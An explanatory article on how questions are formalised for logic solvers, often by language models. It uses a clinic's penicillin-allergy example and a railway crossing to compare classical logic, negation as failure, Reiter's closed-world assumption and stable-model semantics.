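# Hidden Assumptions When Everyday Questions Are Translated into Formal Logic

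## How a question in words becomes a program that a solver can run

Formalization is the translation of a text into a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and exact rules for what each expression means. The word also refers to the resulting formal text. Logicians have formalized arguments by hand for well over a century. In recent years researchers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for this because a formal text can be given to a solver, a program that computes what follows from it. A person can then ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer that a machine derived by explicit rules.

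Ordinary questions leave many points open, but a formal language has to treat each one in a definite way. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient may have penicillin, and the patient's record has no entry on allergies. The patient may have no allergies, or nobody may have asked. The question does not settle which, but every formal language treats missing entries in a fixed way, and that treatment can determine the answer.

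### From question to answer in three steps

A language model first translates the question, along with the facts and rules that bear on it, into formal logic. A solver then computes a result, and the model puts that result back into words. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system of this kind, calls these steps problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. The last step can be a simple lookup that turns "entailed" into "true", but it can take more work. For example, a solver that ranks three vehicles by age returns numbered positions, which must still be converted into "the convertible is the oldest".

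The formal text consists of facts, rules and a query. A fact is a statement made of a predicate, which names a property or relation, and the things it applies to. For example, Age(Peter, 31) means that Peter is 31. A rule joins an if-part to a then-part, as in "if the circuit is complete and has the light bulb, the light bulb is glowing". The query is the statement that the solver tries to prove.

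Only the middle step, the solver's reasoning, comes with a guarantee, and Pan and colleagues call that reasoning faithful as long as the formulation is correct. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) attaches the same condition to a pipeline built on the solver Clingo. On general-knowledge questions, the pipeline got 54.5 percent right, against 60.6 percent for a language model reasoning in prose. Clingo computes deterministically, and only 1.5 percent of the questions ended without an answer, so Chen attributes the errors to formulas that ran properly but misstated the original sentences. For example, one premise might contain "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver could not match. The language models in that experiment were very small and the scores are out of date, but translation is still the weak point because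 a solver has no access to the original sentence and cannot check a formula against it.

### Why attach a solver at all

A language model can also answer directly, or write out its reasoning in prose first (chain-of-thought). Prose reasoning can take steps that do not follow. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) describe one case in *LINC*, where GPT-4 found "no evidence" that platypuses are reptiles and then declared the statement false, which the premises did not support. Their system instead sends formulas to the theorem prover Prover9. With the prover, GPT-4 reached 98.3 percent on a set of synthetic puzzles, far above its chain-of-thought score. On puzzles that experts had written in natural prose, it scored 72.5 percent with the prover and 75.3 percent with chain-of-thought, a difference that could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues reported an average improvement of 18.4 percent over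 chain-of-thought across five datasets.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates current practice with a server that connects language models to Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for giving tools to AI agents. The model writes a program and a query, the server runs them, and the model reads the result. If the program fails to load, the model gets the error message and tries again. On 400 synthetic puzzles, GPT-4.1 scored 76.2 percent alone and 100 percent with Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.8 percent alone, and models with extended reasoning scored 99.8 and 100 percent without a solver, so accuracy on ordinary puzzles is no longer much of a reason to use one.

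The gap reappeared on 200 puzzles that Mensfelt and colleagues chose because the benchmark gives "not" an unusual meaning in them. The reasoning models fell to 95 and 94 percent, while the Prolog pipelines scored 100 and 99. All the systems had received instructions explaining the unusual meaning, but the models reasoning in prose sometimes reverted to the usual one. In the Prolog programs, the unusual meaning was written into the rules, so the solver applied it every time and a reader can inspect it.

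### Logic programs and classical formulas

A formal text can be a set of classical formulas or a logic program, and the two differ in what counts as an answer. For classical formulas the central notion is entailment. Denecker, Lierler and colleagues (2019), in *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming*, give the standard definition. A structure is a set of objects together with a decision, for every predicate, about which objects it holds of; informally, it is one complete way things could stand. A set of formulas *T* entails a formula *φ* when *φ* is true in every structure that makes all of *T* true:

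$$T \models \varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathfrak{A} \models \varphi \ \text{ for every structure } \mathfrak{A} \text{ such that } \mathfrak{A} \models T$$

A consistent set of formulas may entail a statement, entail its negation, or entail neither. In LINC, Prover9 returns these outcomes as True, False and Uncertain.

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a solver derives answers. In its traditional form, the answer is yes if the solver derives the statement and no otherwise, so "uncertain" is never an answer. In the plain-English reading that Lierler (2024) gives in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, each rule becomes an ordinary conditional, but the program as a whole begins with the words "All the agent knows is". Those words come from the way the language combines rules, not from any line of code, and the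 reading of a set of classical formulas includes nothing like them.

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, considered this an important limitation because it kept logic programs from dealing directly with incomplete information. They added another kind of negation, which allows a program to answer "unknown".

### One record, three answers

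A clinic's rule is that a patient who needs penicillin may receive it unless she is allergic. Anna needs penicillin. Her record has no entry on allergies. May she receive it?

Here is the case as a logic program with default negation, where "not p" means that the solver cannot derive p:

```
needs(anna).
may_receive(X) :- needs(X), not allergic(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any individual. Given the query may_receive(anna), the solver matches it to the then-part of the rule, replaces X with anna, and checks the two conditions. The fact needs(anna) meets one of them. To check "not allergic(anna)", the solver tries to derive that Anna is allergic. It finds nothing to derive this from, so it treats the condition as met and answers yes.

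Answer set programming, a more recent form of logic programming, also has explicit negation, which requires a derivation that the statement is false. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) uses a common notation, with "not" for default negation and a minus sign for explicit negation:

```
needs(anna).
may_receive(X) :- needs(X), -allergic(X).
```

The solver can now derive permission only if it can derive that Anna is not allergic, which it cannot. It cannot derive a prohibition either, so under Gelfond and Lifschitz's scheme the answer is "unknown".

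In classical first-order logic the case looks like this:

```
Needs(anna)
∀x ((Needs(x) ∧ ¬Allergic(x)) → MayReceive(x))
```

Both formulas are true in each of two structures. In one, Anna has no allergy, so the rule implies that she may receive penicillin. In the other, she is allergic, so the rule does not apply to her, and she may not receive it. The formulas therefore entail neither permission nor its negation, and a prover returns Uncertain. The result is the same under a stronger rule, that a patient in need may receive penicillin exactly when she is not allergic, because both structures also satisfy that rule.

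All three versions contain only one fact, that Anna needs penicillin, and none includes a statement that she is not allergic. Only one version leads to the conclusion that she gets penicillin. A reviewer comparing each version with the English line by line would find the same predicates in the same places and "unless" translated as a negation each time. Pan and colleagues' condition, that the formulation be correct, therefore does not obviously distinguish the versions.

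The explicit-negation program and the classical formulas agree about Anna, but they are not equivalent. Suppose a doctor adds a note that Anna may not receive penicillin. The classical formulas then entail that she is allergic, because otherwise they could not all be true. The program yields nothing about allergies, because Gelfond and Lifschitz, quoted by Lierler, treat rules as "inference rules, rather than conditionals", and an inference rule runs only from its if-part to its then-part. The program's result seems better here, since the doctor may have had some other reason, such as a drug interaction.

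The direction of a rule matters even more with default negation. *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, a set of lecture notes (Brass, 2022), describes a library program that counts a book as available if the catalogue lists it and the solver cannot derive that someone has borrowed it. In classical logic, this rule is equivalent to the rule that a listed book that is not available is on loan. But if the program uses the second rule instead, Prolog concludes that a book nobody has borrowed is on loan, because no rule is left for deriving that any book is available. Likewise, if the clinic's program instead uses the rule "a patient who needs penicillin and may not receive it is allergic" with default negation, the solver concludes from an empty allergy record that Anna has an allergy.

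Brass's library example also shows that adding a fact can remove an earlier answer. Once the librarian enters the second book as borrowed, the program no longer derives that it is available, just as adding allergic(anna) would remove the yes answer for Anna. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. In classical logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added.

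### Hidden commitments

The "yes" for Anna depends on the unstated assumption that an allergy missing from the record does not exist. This is a hidden commitment, an assumption that affects the answer and comes from the formal language or the translation, not from the question or the stated facts. You can find one by keeping the question and the facts fixed, changing the assumption, and seeing whether the answer changes.

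Some hidden assumptions come from the rules of the formal language. In Prolog, "not" means "the solver cannot derive it", whether or not the writer intended that. Others come from the translator, a person or a language model, who chooses the predicates and the kind of negation. If Anna's record lists a peanut allergy and the translator writes this as allergic(anna), the default-negation program withholds penicillin even though the recorded allergy is to peanuts. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most work in the field, the task is only to produce the formula, and the intended meanings of its symbols are left implicit. Translating the result back into words involves such choices too. If the explicit-negation program derives no permission, the record does not settle the question, so "no, she may not"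 would be a false report.

The instructions that Mensfelt and colleagues give their model show both sources. They describe the model as "a mechanical translator from English to SWI-Prolog", the Prolog implementation they use, and state that a failed query means the answer is false. They also address a problem that affects Anna's case. In the default-negation program, "allergic" occurs only behind a "not", and no fact or rule defines it, so SWI-Prolog stops with an error instead of answering yes. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore tell the model to declare any such predicate in advance. The attempt to derive it then fails without an error, and the "not" succeeds. This is sensible for puzzles whose writers meant everything unstated to be false. In a clinic, the error might have been the only sign that the program held no allergy data at all, though not a dependable one, since an allergy entry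 for any other patient would also have prevented it.

A better formal language would not remove all such commitments, according to an argument that Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) make in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* Reasoning goes on inside a person or machine, but most of what it concerns lies outside, so it uses representations as stand-ins for outside things. The only perfectly accurate stand-in would be the thing itself. Every representation therefore leaves something out, and choosing one means deciding what to attend to. They call these decisions ontological commitments, but concede in a footnote that the phrase is not quite right, since they mean ways of viewing the world rather than claims about what exists.

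In their medical example, the commitments build up in layers. The diagnostic program MYCIN represented medicine as rules linking symptoms to diseases, whereas INTERNIST matched patients against prototypes. Using prototypes was one commitment, and making them prototypes of diseases, grouped by organ system, was another. Someone then had to decide which conditions counted as diseases, and some, such as alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome, were disputed.

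Davis and colleagues add that a representation permits some inferences and not others. Classical logic permits only what the premises entail, while rule-based systems permit the kind of guess an expert would make, which may turn out false. On this view, the default-negation program is a different representation that permits one inference the classical formulas don't, from "no entry" to "no allergy". Whether that inference is reliable depends on how the clinic keeps its records.

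Classical logic is the more cautious choice, and Davis and colleagues grant that its commitments are fairly minimal. But they point out that sound inference rules out errors only in the inference itself. A cautious logic can also miss conclusions that seem obvious to a reader. Olausson and colleagues gave Prover9 a formalization of two sentences, one saying that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the other that Harry read *Walden*. When asked whether Harry gains knowledge, the prover returned Uncertain, because no formula stated that Harry is a person.

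## When what is not recorded counts as false

In the version of Anna's case with default negation, the solver concluded "no allergy" from "no allergy entry". This step uses the closed-world assumption, under which any statement the solver cannot derive from the stated facts and rules is false. Reiter (1977) gave the assumption its standard definition in *On Closed World Data Bases*, and later work usually cites the book chapter that followed in 1978. Imielinski's (1999) review credits Reiter's paper with stating precisely the hidden assumptions people make about a database's contents when they query it.

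### Reiter's definition

One of Reiter's examples is a small school database with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The table records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most readers would answer c and d. In classical logic, the query returns no names, because nothing in the table rules out c or d teaching B. To get the expected answer to every such question, someone would have to add eight negative facts to the table's four positive ones, and in a large database the negative facts would vastly outnumber the positive ones.

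A database that contains only positive statements never entails that something is false. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points this out for sets of definite clauses, which are facts and rules without negation. Such a set would remain true even if every statement its vocabulary can express were true, so it rules nothing out.

Reiter's solution is to add the negative facts by a general rule. A ground atom is a predicate applied to named things, with no variables, such as Allergic(anna). Let *T* be a theory, that is, a set of stated facts and rules. The closed-world version of *T* is then

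$$\mathrm{CWA}(T) = T \cup \{\neg A : A \text{ is a ground atom and } T \not\models A\}$$

The definition adds to *T* the negation of every ground atom that *T* does not entail, and conclusions are then drawn from the enlarged set by classical logic. *T* can entail an atom without listing it. Reiter's inventory example includes the rule that a company called Foobar supplies all widgets. No row states that Foobar supplies widget w1, but this follows from the rule, so the definition does not add the negation of that statement.

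In practice nobody writes the negations down. To find who does not teach B, a program can take the list of teachers and remove those recorded as teaching B. This relies on a separate assumption that the list contains every teacher.

Reiter warns that the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not express that by leaving the row out, because the program would answer that a does not teach C. He still considered the assumption justified in most applications.

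The assumption can also be part of a program's procedure, where nobody reading the stored facts would see it. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes this in language-understanding systems of the 1970s that stored categories as a network. "Dog" has a link up to "mammal", which has a link up to "animate thing", and "reptile" is on another branch. Asked whether the dog Fido is a reptile, the program looks for a path from "dog" up to "reptile", finds none, and answers no. A theorem prover with the same links cannot reach that answer, because no formula states that mammals are not reptiles. The program's answer is correct because no mammal is a reptile. But if someone added "pet" without linking "dog" to it, the program would also conclude that Fido is not a pet.

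### When the added negations contradict the theory

Adding so many sentences could make a consistent theory contradictory. According to one of Reiter's theorems, this never happens with a Horn theory. Each sentence in a Horn theory is a positive fact, a rule with positive conditions and a single positive conclusion, or a ban on a combination of positive statements, such as "no one is both a pupil and a teacher".

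A consistent Horn theory *T* and its added negations cannot contradict each other, because they are all true in the situation where the ground atoms that *T* entails are true and all other ground atoms are false. The added negations are true there by construction, and so are the facts of *T*. A rule "if A and B, then C" also holds. If A and B are true in the situation, then *T* entails both of them, so *T* also entails C, and C is true there too. A ban on A and B together holds as well, because if both were true in the situation, *T* would entail both while forbidding the combination, and so would be inconsistent.

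The argument fails when a theory entails an "or" without entailing either side. Suppose that *T* contains only "p or q". It does not entail p, because q alone might be true, and it does not entail q, because p alone might be true. Reiter's definition therefore adds both negations:

$$\{\,p \lor q,\ \neg p,\ \neg q\,\}$$

No situation makes all three true. The same contradiction could arise in a clinic. Suppose Anna once took penicillin and ibuprofen together and developed a rash, and her doctor recorded that she is allergic to one or the other. The closed-world assumption adds that she is allergic to neither. A classical prover can derive any statement from such a contradiction. The contradiction would be harder to notice in a program that applies the assumption to one question at a time. It would answer that she is not allergic to penicillin and, in response to a separate question, that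 she is not allergic to ibuprofen.

In 1982 the computer scientist Jack Minker proposed a more cautious version, the generalized closed-world assumption, which counts an atom as false only if it is false in every minimal model of *T*. A model of *T* is a situation in which all of *T* is true, and it is minimal if no other model makes only some of the same atoms true. The theory "p or q" has two minimal models, one in which only p is true and one in which only q is true. Each atom is true in one of them, so neither counts as false. An unrelated atom r is false in both, so it still counts as false.

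Minker's version leaves open whether penicillin or ibuprofen caused Anna's rash, but it still implies that she is not allergic to aspirin. Gelfond, one of the two researchers who introduced explicit negation, observes that such databases can express only limited incompleteness because they still rely on an implicit form of the closed-world assumption. The doctor can record "one of these two drugs", but not that nobody asked about aspirin.

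The clinic's rule causes the same contradiction when it is written in classical logic. It isn't a Horn rule, because it has the condition "not allergic". Since Anna needs penicillin, the rule implies that she is allergic or is permitted to receive it. The theory entails neither alternative, so Reiter's definition adds that she is not allergic and that she is not permitted to receive penicillin. Together these contradict the rule. Minker's version adds neither negation, so the answer for Anna becomes "unknown". The logic program avoids the contradiction because its rule runs only from the conditions to the conclusion. The solver first finds that Anna is not allergic and then derives that she is permitted to receive penicillin. You can get the same result in classical logic by applying the closed-world assumption only to allergies. This adds one sentence, that Anna is not allergic, and the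 rule then implies that she is permitted to receive penicillin.

### How a new entry withdraws a conclusion

With Reiter's definition, you can trace why an allergy entry removes the yes for Anna. If the assumption applies only to allergies, the steps before the entry are:

1. The theory does not entail Allergic(anna).
2. The assumption therefore adds ¬Allergic(anna).
3. With the rule, this entails MayReceive(anna).

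Once a nurse enters Allergic(anna), the first step fails, and so do the other two. The nurse only added a sentence, but the set of assumed negations shrank because it depends on the whole theory.

If someone had recorded "Anna is not allergic" as a fact, the nurse's entry would contradict it, and a consistency check would show that one of the two is wrong. When the program has only assumed that Anna is not allergic, the nurse's entry replaces that assumption without any conflict. This makes corrections easy, but the program gives no sign that its answer was different an hour earlier.

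Reiter also showed that in a consistent Horn theory under the closed-world assumption, bans don't affect the answer to any query, so a translator could leave them all out. But bans are still useful for catching bad entries. In his toy world of blocks on a table, block C2 supports block C3. If someone then enters that C3 supports C2, only the ban on two blocks supporting each other exposes the mistake. A language model's translation could therefore pass every test question and still lack the bans needed to detect an impossible fact.

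### Open and local closed worlds

The open-world assumption treats a statement as unknown if the solver can neither derive nor refute it. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare it with the closed-world assumption on a small database about Marie Curie. A knowledge base is a large collection of facts, usually stored as subject, relation and object. If the database lists only Polish citizenship for Curie, the answer to whether she was a Polish citizen is "yes" under both assumptions. For Australian citizenship, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". A query for prize winners who are not US citizens returns Curie and many others under the closed-world assumption, but nobody under the open-world assumption, because the database might be missing anyone's US citizenship.

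Razniewski and colleagues conclude that both assumptions have severe shortcomings. If a database contains only positive statements, a query can never return "no" under the open-world assumption, while under the closed-world assumption it returns "no" even where the answer should be "unknown". The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that applies the closed-world assumption only to the kinds of fact for which someone has declared the records complete.

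*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether language models follow such declarations. Its procedure first applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. The queried statement is true if it is among the results and false if its negation is explicitly recorded. Otherwise it is missing, and its value depends on the assumption in force. Under an open world it is unknown, and under a closed world it is false. Under a local closed world it is false if its predicate is on the list of complete predicates, and unknown if not.

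In one of their cases, Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval, but the record contains nothing about approval. May Service F go into production? The open-world answer is "unknown" and the closed-world answer is "no". The local answer depends on whether "may deploy" is on the list. Declaring the record of approvals complete would not be enough to get a "no". Service F would then definitely lack approval, but the rule gives one way into production without excluding others. Excluding them takes a further assumption, completion, which treats the listed conditions as the only ones.

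A declaration can cover just part of a predicate. Razniewski and colleagues describe completeness assertions as narrow as "all of Marie Curie's doctoral students are in the database". A reader can then conclude that a physicist missing from the list was not her doctoral student. Such assertions already exist outside logic. The film database IMDb, for example, marks some cast lists as complete. Completeness assertions can go out of date, so some carry a date. A list of Einstein's own publications that was complete in 2018 is probably still complete, but a list of books about him is not. In a clinic, an allergy list might be complete as of the day a patient filled in a questionnaire.

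Without such assertions, a program can guess where the data is complete. Under the partial completeness assumption, if a subject has at least one entry for a relation, the listed entries are the only ones. If Anna's record lists a peanut allergy, this suggests that somebody asked her about allergies, so the missing penicillin entry is stronger evidence that she has no penicillin allergy than it would be in an empty record. In one evaluation that Razniewski and colleagues report, the rule raised the accuracy of inferred negative statements by 27 percent. It works very well for relations with one or a few values, such as birthplace, but it remains hard to predict whether a database lists all of someone's spouses. The rule also fails in their Curie example, which lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French one.

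For some relations, no complete list could exist. Razniewski and colleagues mention Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin and perhaps walking or eating chocolate. The closed-world assumption requires each statement about hobbies to be definitely true or false, so someone has to decide what counts as a hobby before asking whether the list is complete.

### When a missing entry is good evidence

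People often reason from the absence of information, and sometimes they are right to. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gives the example of his belief that he has no older brother. His parents never told him this, and he did not work it out from other evidence. He believes he would know if he had an older brother, and he knows of none, so he concludes that he has none.

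Moore contrasts this with default reasoning, which can lead to a similar belief. Someone might think that most MIT graduates are eldest sons and conclude that a particular graduate probably is one too. That conclusion can be false even if the premise is true, whereas the conclusion of the older-brother argument has to be true if both premises are. Moore calls the older-brother argument autoepistemic, meaning that it is about one's own knowledge or beliefs. Both kinds of reasoning are nonmonotonic. Default conclusions are tentative from the start, while the truth of "I know of no older brother" can change as the speaker learns more, because it refers to what the speaker knows at the time.

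The closed-world assumption about Anna has the same form as Moore's argument. If Anna were allergic, her allergy would be recorded. It isn't recorded, so she is not allergic. The reasoning is valid, but the first premise may not be true. People would nearly always know if they had an older brother, because families talk about their members, but whether a drug allergy is recorded depends on whether anyone asked about it.

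This also affects how to handle a correction. Moore points out that someone who believes they already know every flightless bird cannot consistently accept a new example and keep that belief. Suppose the clinic discovers that Anna has been allergic since childhood. The discovery refutes the premise that the record would show any allergy, so the clinic loses its reason to trust the other empty allergy fields. But a program that uses the closed-world assumption changes only Anna's answer and still reads the other empty fields as "no allergy".

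A missing entry can also count as evidence by convention. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, classify the older-brother example under familiarity ("you would know it") but the closed-world assumption under conversation, where something holds unless the speaker indicates otherwise. The publisher of Reiter's airline schedule, for example, lists every direct flight and expects passengers to conclude that there are no others. If the airline were unsure about a flight from Vancouver to Chicago, leaving it out would mislead them.

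Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company database of all employees and orders, for student registration, and for membership in major sports leagues. A person becomes a student by formally registering, so the register is unlikely to miss anyone. But a person can have an allergy that no one has recorded.

General knowledge bases are far from complete. Razniewski and colleagues cite a study that used text to work out how many children 86,200 people in Wikidata had. Wikidata listed all the children of only 2.65 percent of them. The automatic extraction of these counts was right more than 90 percent of the time, so errors in the counts cannot account for a gap this large. Wikidata grew from 20 million statements in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023, and the share for children may have improved.

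Another study compared DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, with statements that a program had extracted from Wikipedia's text. DBpedia contained 18 percent of the statements in full and 23 percent in part, and the other 59 percent were missing. It had no way of expressing 42 percent of the statements, so a missing fact may mean only that the vocabulary has no predicate for it. In a comparison with elementary science texts, five knowledge bases contained between 0.1 and 23.2 percent of the texts' statements, even with lenient matching.

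### How often "no entry" is wrong

How strongly a blank suggests that a fact is false depends on two quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of cases in which the fact is true, and let *r* be the share of those true cases that the record contains. Razniewski and colleagues call *r* recall. Suppose the record has no false entries.

Out of *N* patients, *bN* have the allergy, and the clinic has recorded *rbN* of them. That leaves *b*(1 − *r*)*N* allergic patients with no entry. The other (1 − *b*)*N* patients have no allergy and no entry. The chance that a patient without an entry is allergic is therefore

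$$P(\text{allergic} \mid \text{no entry}) = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients are allergic and the clinic has recorded 60 of the 100. Of the 940 patients with no entry, 40 are allergic, or 4.3 percent. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 have another condition and the clinic has again recorded 60 percent of the cases, or 300. That leaves 700 patients with no entry, 200 with the condition and 500 without it, so 28.6 percent of them have it. The clinic was equally thorough in both cases, but reading a missing entry as "no" is nearly seven times as likely to be wrong in the second.

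More invented values show how the two quantities interact:

| Patients with the condition (*b*) | Share of them on record (*r*) | Chance that a patient with no entry has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 60% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 78.3% |

In the last row, reading a blank as "no" is wrong more often than right. If the record contains none of the true cases (*r* = 0), the formula reduces to *b*, so a blank gives no information beyond the base rate. If it contains all of them (*r* = 1), the error rate is zero for any base rate below 100 percent, and Moore's premise holds exactly.

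An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 patients are new and nobody has asked them about allergies, while the clinic has questioned the other 600 thoroughly. If a tenth of each group is allergic, the record includes all 60 allergic patients among those questioned and none of the 40 among the new patients. The overall error rate is still 4.3 percent, but a blank is wrong for 10 percent of the new patients and for none of the others. If the clinic declares allergy data complete only for patients it has questioned, a local closed world keeps the negative answers for those patients, which are all correct, and returns "unknown" for the new ones.

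The chance of error also grows when a rule depends on several blanks. Suppose a treatment requires that a patient have none of five conditions, and the blank for each condition is wrong 4.3 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the five blanks will be wrong about 20 percent of the time.

The base rate should be that of the questions people actually ask. Razniewski and colleagues report a test in which the closed-world assumption produced negative statements that were correct 93 percent of the time, but people judged fewer than 7 percent of them interesting. Most were like "Stephen Hawking's capital is not Paris", which is true because almost any random combination of a person and a relation is false. People tend to ask about things that might well be true, such as whether Harvard has a physics department. For such questions *b* is much higher, so the 93 percent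 figure is a poor guide to how often a "no" would be right.

The closed-world assumption is therefore close to harmless when the record contains nearly all the true cases, as with student registration, or when the fact is very rare among the cases people ask about. It is also harmless when "no" and "unknown" would lead to the same action. A traveller who finds no direct flight in the schedule will look for a connection whether the flight doesn't exist or the schedule omits it. For Anna, the answers lead to different actions. She gets penicillin if the answer is "no allergy", but the nurse asks her first if it is "unknown".

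## When "not" means "cannot be derived"

Reiter's definition covers every statement that a theory fails to entail, but a solver still needs a way to find out that a statement does not follow. Prolog searches for a derivation and answers "no" if the search fails. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) recount in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* that Prolog had this rule by 1975 and that researchers then spent years working out what its "not" meant. Researchers arrived at several accounts, which can give different answers to the same question about a program.

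### Negation as failure

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) states the rule that a solver may infer "not P" if it tries every possible proof of P and each one fails. If the solver derives P, "not P" fails. If the search never ends, the solver gives no answer.

Fodor, in *Negation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a definition of "not" that takes two lines of Prolog:

```
not(P) :- call(P), !, fail.
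not(P).
```

On the first line, Prolog tries to derive P. If it succeeds, the exclamation mark stops it from trying the second line, and "fail" makes "not P" fail. If P cannot be derived, Prolog moves on to the second line, which always succeeds, so "not P" succeeds even though Prolog never looked for evidence against P.

Because "not" is a search, the order of conditions can matter. Suppose someone writes the clinic's rule with its two conditions swapped:

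```
may_receive(X) :- not allergic(X), needs(X).
```

Anna needs penicillin and has no allergy entry, and another patient, Ben, is allergic. If a nurse asks about Anna by name, the answer is still yes. But if the nurse asks who may receive penicillin, X does not yet stand for anyone when Prolog reaches "not allergic(X)". Prolog therefore looks for anyone it can prove allergic and finds Ben, so the condition fails and the list comes back empty. If needs(X) comes first, X already stands for Anna when Prolog checks for allergies, and the list includes her. In English, "needs it and isn't allergic" means the same as "isn't allergic and needs it", so a translator has no reason to expect the order to matter.

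The procedure also answers fewer questions than Reiter's definition does. Suppose a program's only rules are that Anna has the flu if Ben has it and that Ben has it if Anna does. The rules don't entail that either of them has the flu, so under the closed-world assumption neither does. But to prove that Anna has the flu, Prolog tries to prove that Ben does, which leads it back to Anna, so it loops forever and never gives an answer.

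Clark justified negation as failure by proving that its conclusions follow in classical logic from the program's completion, which treats the listed conditions as the only ones. The rule is therefore sound if the writer meant the conditions that way.

### The railway crossing

A failed search is a poor reason to act when a mistake would be costly. The standard example comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Schweimeier and Schroeder, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, trace its first publication to a 1990 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz, the forerunner of their 1991 article on explicit negation. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. With default negation, the rule is

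```
cross :- not train.
```

and with explicit negation it is

```
cross :- -train.
```

Schweimeier and Schroeder call the default version dangerous. If something blocks the driver's view, the program cannot derive that a train is coming, so it lets the bus cross. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) makes the same point with track sensors, which may send no signal because there is no train or because they are broken. The version with explicit negation requires a positive report that the track is clear.

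Explicit negation can still depend on missing information, however. In a fuller version of the program, Schweimeier and Schroeder include a rule for deriving that there is no train:

```
-train :- not train, wear_glasses.
```

If there is no evidence of a train and the driver is wearing glasses, the program concludes that no train is coming, and the bus may cross. This is a small local closed world, in which the glasses are supposed to make not seeing a train good evidence that none is coming. But glasses don't help a driver whose view is blocked, so the program can still let the bus cross in front of a train. A reviewer who sees a minus sign in a program therefore has to find the fact or rule that supports it.

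The choice also arises for prohibitions. The rule "-cross :- train" forbids crossing when there is evidence of a train, while "-cross :- not -train" forbids it unless there is evidence that no train is coming. With no information either way, only the second, more cautious rule forbids the bus from crossing.

A program that has both kinds of negation can treat ignorance as a case of its own. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses a version of the crossing with three actions:

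```
cross  :- -train.
wait   :- train.
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

The driver listens if the program can derive neither that a train is coming nor that none is. Once a train has passed, "train" should be deleted from the record so that the driver listens. Replacing it with "-train" would send the bus across, possibly into the path of another train. Similarly, a clinic that finds it entered another patient's allergy in Anna's record should delete the entry, but the mistake gives it no grounds to record that she is not allergic.

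Gelfond and Lifschitz used the same pattern in a scholarship example that Denecker and colleagues analyse. A school's policy makes students eligible if they have high grades, or if they have fair grades and belong to a minority. Students whose grades are neither fair nor high are ineligible. The school interviews anyone for whom it can derive neither eligibility nor ineligibility. Mary has high grades, so she is eligible. The school interviews Brit, a minority student whose grades are missing from the database, and David, who has fair grades and does not belong to a minority. An interview could supply Brit's grades, but the policy has no rule for students like David. "Unknown" can therefore mean either that a fact is missing or that a rule is missing.

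### Stable models and the reduct

Prolog's "not" depends on how the search runs. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, defined "not" without a search procedure. The idea is to guess which statements are true, use the guess to settle every "not", and check whether the rules then produce exactly the guessed statements.

Let Π be a program in which every rule with variables has been replaced by its instances for particular individuals, and let *M* be the guess, a set of ground atoms. The test has four steps:

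1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in *M*.
2. In the remaining rules, delete all the "not" conditions. They hold, because their atoms are not in *M*.
3. The rules that are left contain no negation. Start from the facts and apply these rules until nothing new follows.
4. If the result is exactly *M*, then *M* is a stable model.

The program left after the deletions is the reduct, written Π with a superscript *M*:

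$$\Pi^M = \{\, A \leftarrow B_1,\dots,B_m \;:\; (A \leftarrow B_1,\dots,B_m,\ \text{not } C_1,\dots,\text{not } C_n) \in \Pi \ \text{ and no } C_i \in M \,\}$$

If Γ(*M*) stands for everything that follows from the reduct, then *M* is a stable model when Γ(*M*) = *M*.

For Anna, the original program comes down to one fact, that she needs penicillin, and one rule, that she may receive it if she needs it and "not allergic" holds. One guess is that the true statements are needs(anna) and may_receive(anna). Since allergic(anna) is not in the guess, the "not" condition is removed from the rule. Both statements can then be derived from the reduct, so the guess is a stable model.

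Another possible guess is needs(anna) and allergic(anna). The first step deletes the rule, which leaves only the fact that Anna needs penicillin. The guess fails because allergic(anna) cannot be derived from that fact. In classical logic, the guess describes a possible situation and is even a minimal model, but the stable-model test rejects it because no fact or rule supports the allergy.

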